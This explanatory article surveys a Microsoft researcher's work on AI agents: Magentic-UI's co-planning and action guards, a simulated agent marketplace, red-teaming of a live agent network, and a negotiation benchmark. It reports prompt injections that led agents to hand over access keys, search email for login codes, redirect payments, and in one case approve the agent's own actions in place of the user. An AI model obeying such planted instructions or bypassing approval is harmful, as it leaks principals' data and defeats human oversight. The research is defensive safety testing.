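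### Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI, released in May 2025, is a version of Magentic-One designed to test answers to these problems. Bansal was a co-lead and the second of 20 authors on its technical report. He describes Magentic-UI on his home page as offering planning with users, guardrails and transparency, "not autonomy for its own sake". He writes on his CV that he studies "how to keep humans in control" of agents.

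Before it acts, Magentic-UI asks about anything unclear in the request and shows the user a plan in plain language. The user can edit the steps and has to accept the plan before work begins. Mozannar and colleagues call this co-planning. In one of their examples, a user asks for a laptop charger and the agent plans to look on Amazon. The user knows that only Microsoft sells the official one and changes the step. This takes a few seconds and might save the user from having to return the wrong charger later.

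Once the work starts, the user can watch the agent's browser, pause the agent, or take over the mouse and keyboard. The Orchestrator treats the user as another member of the team and can ask them for clarification or for help with something like a CAPTCHA, though it is instructed to try the other agents first. Users can run several tasks at once and save a successful plan for next time.

Action guards cover the steps that are hard to undo. The developers classify each type of action as never, always or possibly irreversible. The agent can scroll without approval because scrolling is never irreversible, but the user must approve file uploads, which always are. Clicking a button might be irreversible, so a language model judges whether that particular click needs approval. The agent also works in an isolated environment, with a fresh browser that holds none of the user's passwords or logins,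 and needs permission to visit websites outside an allowed list.

### Tests with simulated and real users

The largest measured benefit comes from a test with simulated users. On 162 GAIA questions, Magentic-UI running on GPT-4o answered 30.3 percent correctly by itself and 51.9 percent with help from a language model that played the user and had a human-written plan for solving each question. Magentic-UI asked for help in only 10 percent of tasks.

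As much as 18 points of the 21.6-point gain could have come from the simulated user answering the questions itself. It gave an answer whenever Magentic-UI failed to produce one, which happened in 18 percent of tasks, and the plans it held often contained the correct answer. Mozannar and colleagues tuned the simulated user to avoid giving answers away and found that it still did so in 6 percent of tasks, but they checked only the tasks where Magentic-UI produced the final answer.

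A second simulated user had no plan but ran on a stronger model, o4-mini, and accuracy rose to 42.6 percent. The agents scored 42.5 percent on GAIA's separate test questions when the researchers ran them on o4-mini without a user. The question sets differ, so the similar scores may be partly luck, but they suggest that a developer could get much the same benefit by using the stronger model throughout.

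Twelve real people took part in a separate study, each for an hour. All had some familiarity with agents, but none had used Magentic-UI. They used it to run three tasks at the same time: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes into a file, and working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. The system scored 74.6 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, but only five participants said they would like to use it often, and the main complaint was that it was slow.

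Participants liked co-planning and mostly used it to add their own preferences. Some were frustrated when the agent didn't adopt a change they made later. Participants wanted to approve payments and emails themselves, but half found it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. So the right number of interruptions depends on the person as well as the action.

Participants varied in how carefully they checked the agent's work. One reviewed the code and every screenshot. Another saw that the agent had found five of six recipes and decided that was good enough. A third noticed that it was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." This last case is a small example of the overreliance that Bansal had studied in AI-advised decisions, and it happened even though the interface had shown the user the problem. Mozannar and colleagues did not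 compare people working with and without the system, so the study can't show whether it saved time or led to complementary performance.

The team's safety tests are more informative about the controls. They wrote 24 attacks, including fake browser updates and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a web page for an agent to read and obey. None worked against Magentic-UI in its normal configuration. With the protections switched off, the agents, running on GPT-4o, still resisted the tricks designed for people, but prompt injections got them to hand over private access keys and search email for login codes. One injection got the agent to log in to Magentic-UI's own interface and approve its actions in the user's place. The system's resistance to these attacks therefore depended mostly on the protections, at least with that model. But 24 attacks written by the system's own developers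 can't establish that the protections would stop a determined outsider.

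## Agents that act for different people (late 2025–2026)

According to his CV, Bansal became a Principal Researcher in November 2025. In September 2026, Microsoft Research still listed him as a researcher at its AI Frontiers lab. He has co-led MarkItDown, a popular tool that converts documents into a simple text format for language models.

In AutoGen, Magentic-One and Magentic-UI, all the agents worked for the same user. Much of Bansal's work since late 2025 is about agents that work for different people, whose interests may conflict. An agent's principal is the person it acts for. On his home page, Bansal describes his current work as "building useful societies of agents".

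### A simulated market

A restaurant's website may not mention everything a customer wants to know, and phoning twenty restaurants to ask takes a long time. An agent could ask them all quickly, especially if each restaurant had an agent to answer. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built an open-source simulation to study how a market of such agents might work. Bansal is the first of 24 authors, who include economists, and calls himself a co-lead of the project.

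Suppose a customer wants crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. At the start, her agent has no information about which restaurants offer these, and the restaurants' agents have no information about her budget. Her agent searches the market, gets a list of restaurants with short descriptions, and messages some of them to ask about menus, prices and amenities. A restaurant's agent can answer in plain text or send an order proposal listing the items, quantities and prices. The customer's agent accepts a proposal by paying for it.

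The main experiments had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. One version of the market sold Mexican food and the other sold home improvement services. The researchers scored each purchase by the customer's utility:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes every item and amenity the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the items, so a meal that costs $20 on average has a value of $40. A customer who pays $22 for that meal at a restaurant with everything she wants gets a utility of 40 − 22 = 18. If her agent chooses a $16 meal at a restaurant without the live music she asked for, her utility is −16. Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all purchases, so it depends much more on finding suitable businesses than on saving a few dollars.

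With an ordinary keyword search, agents running on the commercial models did better than simple rules that picked a business at random, or the cheapest one, from those that sold the right items. When the search instead gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare. These results show that the agents could ask useful questions and act on the answers. No people shopped in the market for comparison, so the results don't show whether customers would be better off using an agent.

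### More options, worse purchases

In the restaurant market, consumer welfare fell when the researchers raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, even though an agent can read a hundred results much faster than a person can. It fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate what the model could do.

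Most models contacted only a few businesses, however long the list of results was. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more, sending over 100 messages per customer when it had 100 results, but its total welfare still fell from about 1,700 to 1,350, according to a post released with Microsoft Research's paper *Magentic Marketplace*. Bansal and colleagues suggest that conversations with unsuitable businesses fill up the model's context and make it more likely that the first offers to arrive are bad.

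Agents usually took the first offer, choosing it 60 to 100 percent of the time across the models and both markets. A business could therefore gain more by answering quickly than by improving its product or lowering its price. The paper reports that agents were 10 to 30 times as likely to choose the first offer as the third, but in the home improvement market GPT-4.1 was only about 4.5 times as likely to do so (60 percent against 13.3 percent).

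Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026), a later project by some of the same researchers, gives the rate of first-offer acceptance as "up to 93%". Claude Sonnet 4.5 had that rate in one test, but GPT-4o and the small open model Qwen3-4B both reached 100 percent in the same test. Nearly all the published rates are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each model made about 15 purchases in each market. That is enough to establish a strong preference for the first offer, but too few to rank the models.

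The researchers also let some businesses put false or manipulative text in their descriptions, including fake awards, invented reviews and prompt injections. Customers' agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 were almost unaffected. When the agents ran on GPT-4o, Qwen3-4B or OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, prompt injections often redirected every payment to the manipulative business. Agents running on Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B also paid manipulative businesses more when the descriptions contained fake awards or reviews.

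Microsoft Research concludes that agents "should assist, not replace, human decision-making". The experiments did not test this joint view of the team, because no person reviewed the purchases. The market also carried nothing over from earlier transactions. In a real market, a business that lied about its awards might lose customers later, but an attacker could keep adjusting the lie until it worked. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to how current agents would shop.

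### A live network of agents

Agents in the simulated market interacted only to make purchases. The next study used a live internal platform at Microsoft, where more than 100 agents had been posting, trading and exchanging messages for weeks. Each agent acted for a real person and activated every few minutes to decide what to do. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5. Researchers then red-teamed the platform, attacking it to find weaknesses. Bansal is the first of 17 people credited on the resulting Microsoft Research report, *Red-teaming a network of agents* (April 2026).

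The report describes four risks that arise when agents interact:

- **Propagation:** a harmful message spreads from agent to agent and collects private data along the way.
- **Amplification:** agents repeat a false claim and invent evidence for it.
- **Trust capture:** an attacker takes control of the process that agents use to check one another's claims.
- **Invisibility:** information passes through so many agents that none of them can tell where an attack began.

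In the test of propagation, one message reached all six agents in the test group, and each disclosed private data. The message kept circulating for more than twelve minutes and used over 100 language model calls, at the expense of the agents' principals. In another test, a false accusation against one agent drew 299 comments from 42 agents. One agent wrote 108 of them, so the total overstates how widely agents joined in.

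Some agents resisted, and a few began warning others about suspicious activity without being told to. One wrote a post about privacy that became one of the most popular on the platform, and other agents later used similar language when they refused attacks that had worked before. This may be an early sign that agents can spread good habits as well as bad ones. But the report describes individual cases and does not compare the platform with one that lacked the post, so the post may not have caused the refusals.

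Microsoft Research argues that tests of single agents miss these risks. The argument is most convincing for invisibility, since only someone who can trace messages across the whole network can find the source. Propagation also depends on a weakness in each agent, because a message stops spreading if the agent receiving it refuses to cooperate. Microsoft Research recommends that platforms keep records of who told what to whom and limit how far and how fast messages can spread, and that models learn to treat messages from other agents as untrusted. Bansal's early studies examined when people should rely on an AI's advice, and a similar question now applies to when agents should rely on each other.

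Bansal was third author of *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The paper found that arguments most people would consider absurd could sometimes persuade an AI negotiator to accept a deal worse than no deal.

### Measuring how well an agent serves its user

An agent can finish a task and still serve its principal badly, for instance by paying too much for the right product. Microsoft researchers released SocialReasoning-Bench in May 2026 to measure this. Bansal is the fifth of its nine authors. The benchmark tests what the researchers call social reasoning, which means working out what the other party wants, and what to reveal or resist, in order to serve the principal.

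In the calendar task, another person's agent asks for a meeting, and the agent under test has to agree on a time. The tested agent has a score from 0 to 1 for how much its user likes each time slot. The other agent's preferences are the exact opposite, and its first request always conflicts with something in the user's calendar. At least three other slots are free for both people.

In the marketplace task, the agent buys one product. The buyer's private limit is the most the user would pay, and the seller's is the least it would accept. The seller's limit is lower, so both sides could accept any price between the two, but the seller always starts above the buyer's limit. Negotiations in both tasks last at most ten rounds.

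Outcome optimality is the share of the available value that the agent wins for its user. For a purchase inside the possible range, it is:

outcome optimality = (buyer's limit − price) ÷ (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

Suppose the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept as little as $60, which leaves $40 to divide between them. If they agree on $90, the buyer gets $10 of the $40, for a score of 0.25. A price of $60 would score 1, and a price of $100 would score 0.

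An agent that accepts the first offer could still get a good score if the offer happened to be generous. The benchmark therefore also measures due diligence, the share of the agent's decisions that match those of a fixed set of rules for a competent negotiator. The rules include gathering information before acting, starting with a favorable proposal, and giving ground only after trying better options. With a cutoff of 0.5 on each measure, every negotiation falls into one of four groups:

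| | Low due diligence | High due diligence |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | Lucky | Robust |
| Poor outcome | Negligent | Ineffective |

The researchers tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The basic prompt described only the agent's role and tools. The defensive prompt added instructions for the agent to check every source of information and push for the best result for its user.

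### Closed deals, poor prices

The agents almost always booked the meeting or bought the product. In the marketplace, however, all four models had outcome optimality at or near zero, so they paid close to the most their users would accept. GPT-4.1 was negligent in 95 percent of these negotiations. The other three were ineffective in roughly 90 percent, meaning they generally followed a sensible process but still got a poor price.

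The defensive prompt raised GPT-5.4's outcome optimality by 0.21 in the calendar task and 0.12 in the marketplace, the largest gains of any model. GPT-4.1's scores barely changed. The basic prompt may have left unclear how hard the user wanted the agent to bargain, but results were weak even with the defensive prompt, so this was not the only problem.

The low marketplace scores may also reflect the setup. The seller always ran on Gemini 3 Flash at a medium reasoning setting. The same model did badly as a buyer too, even at a high setting, so a stronger model can't be the only reason the seller did well. Sellers always made the first offer, and a high opening price may have influenced the rest of the negotiation. Letting the buyer make the first offer in half the tasks would help separate this effect from poor bargaining.

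Results were better in the calendar task, where each model was robust in more than half of the negotiations. GPT-4.1 reached 63 percent and Gemini 3 Flash 90 percent. Microsoft Research also says that the agents settled below the midpoint of outcome optimality on average, which is hard to reconcile with Gemini 3 Flash's 90 percent. If at least 90 percent of its outcomes scored 0.5 or higher, those outcomes would have to average less than 0.56 for its overall average to fall below 0.5. The two results may come from different prompts.

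When the other party tried to manipulate the agent, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused calendar requests with any regularity. The other three models rarely refused, and their outcomes got much worse. Agents refused more often in the marketplace, but when they negotiated there, their scores were about as low as with honest sellers.

The researchers acknowledge several limits. The benchmark treats every counterparty alike, although someone scheduling a meeting with a senior executive may prefer a compromise to the best possible time. Each negotiation involves only two parties and has no effect on later ones. The scenarios are in English and reflect American business customs. The outcome of some tasks, such as writing a sensitive message, may not be measurable with a single number.

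In September 2026, Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* page still listed results for only the original four models. The scores therefore cover models available in the spring of 2026, and later models may negotiate better.

### Training a small model to negotiate

If the agents bargain badly because they were trained to be agreeable, different training might help. In August 2026, six of Bansal's co-authors on the benchmark tested this idea without him. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, argue that openness and a readiness to agree make an assistant pleasant to use but can lead it to reveal private information or give in too soon. Their method, SocialRL, has a model practice negotiating and uses reinforcement learning to favor behavior that gets better results for its principal.

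They applied it to a model with 4 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. They trained it in six settings, including both tasks from SocialReasoning-Bench, a job negotiation and bargaining over second-hand goods. On new scenarios from the same settings, the final model's average utility was 0.627, compared with 0.625 for GPT-4.1, 0.619 for GPT-5.1 and 0.613 for GPT-5.2. The small model essentially matched the much larger ones. The newer GPT models also did no better than GPT-4.1, so their general improvements had not made them better negotiators on average.

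After training as a buyer, the model opened below its target price 78 percent of the time, up from 3 percent. This is good evidence that training can correct a specific weakness. Training in one setting also improved results in others with a similar structure, but had no effect in settings with little in common. The larger models used for comparison had not received the same training in these kinds of negotiation. The score of 0.627 is also an average over six settings, so it cannot be used to tell whether the model solved the pricing problem in the marketplace task.

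### Bansal's own views

Bansal discussed the wider purpose of this research in a Microsoft Research Forum talk, *Magentic Marketplace: Testing societies of agents at scale*. He expects everyone to have a personal agent before long, and he thinks groups of agents could save people time in areas such as shopping, hiring and supply chains. He asked how people can trust agents they don't control, which may know things their own agent doesn't and may have competing goals.

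He proposed testing agents together first. If agents are going to make high-stakes decisions for people, he said, "we should understand their behaviors and biases before deployment and not after". He left open which guardrails such systems need and how to design a market with AI on both sides. In the talk, on his home page and in his CV, he addresses manipulation, agent failures and human oversight, but takes no position on AI regulation or longer-term risks such as losing control of advanced AI.
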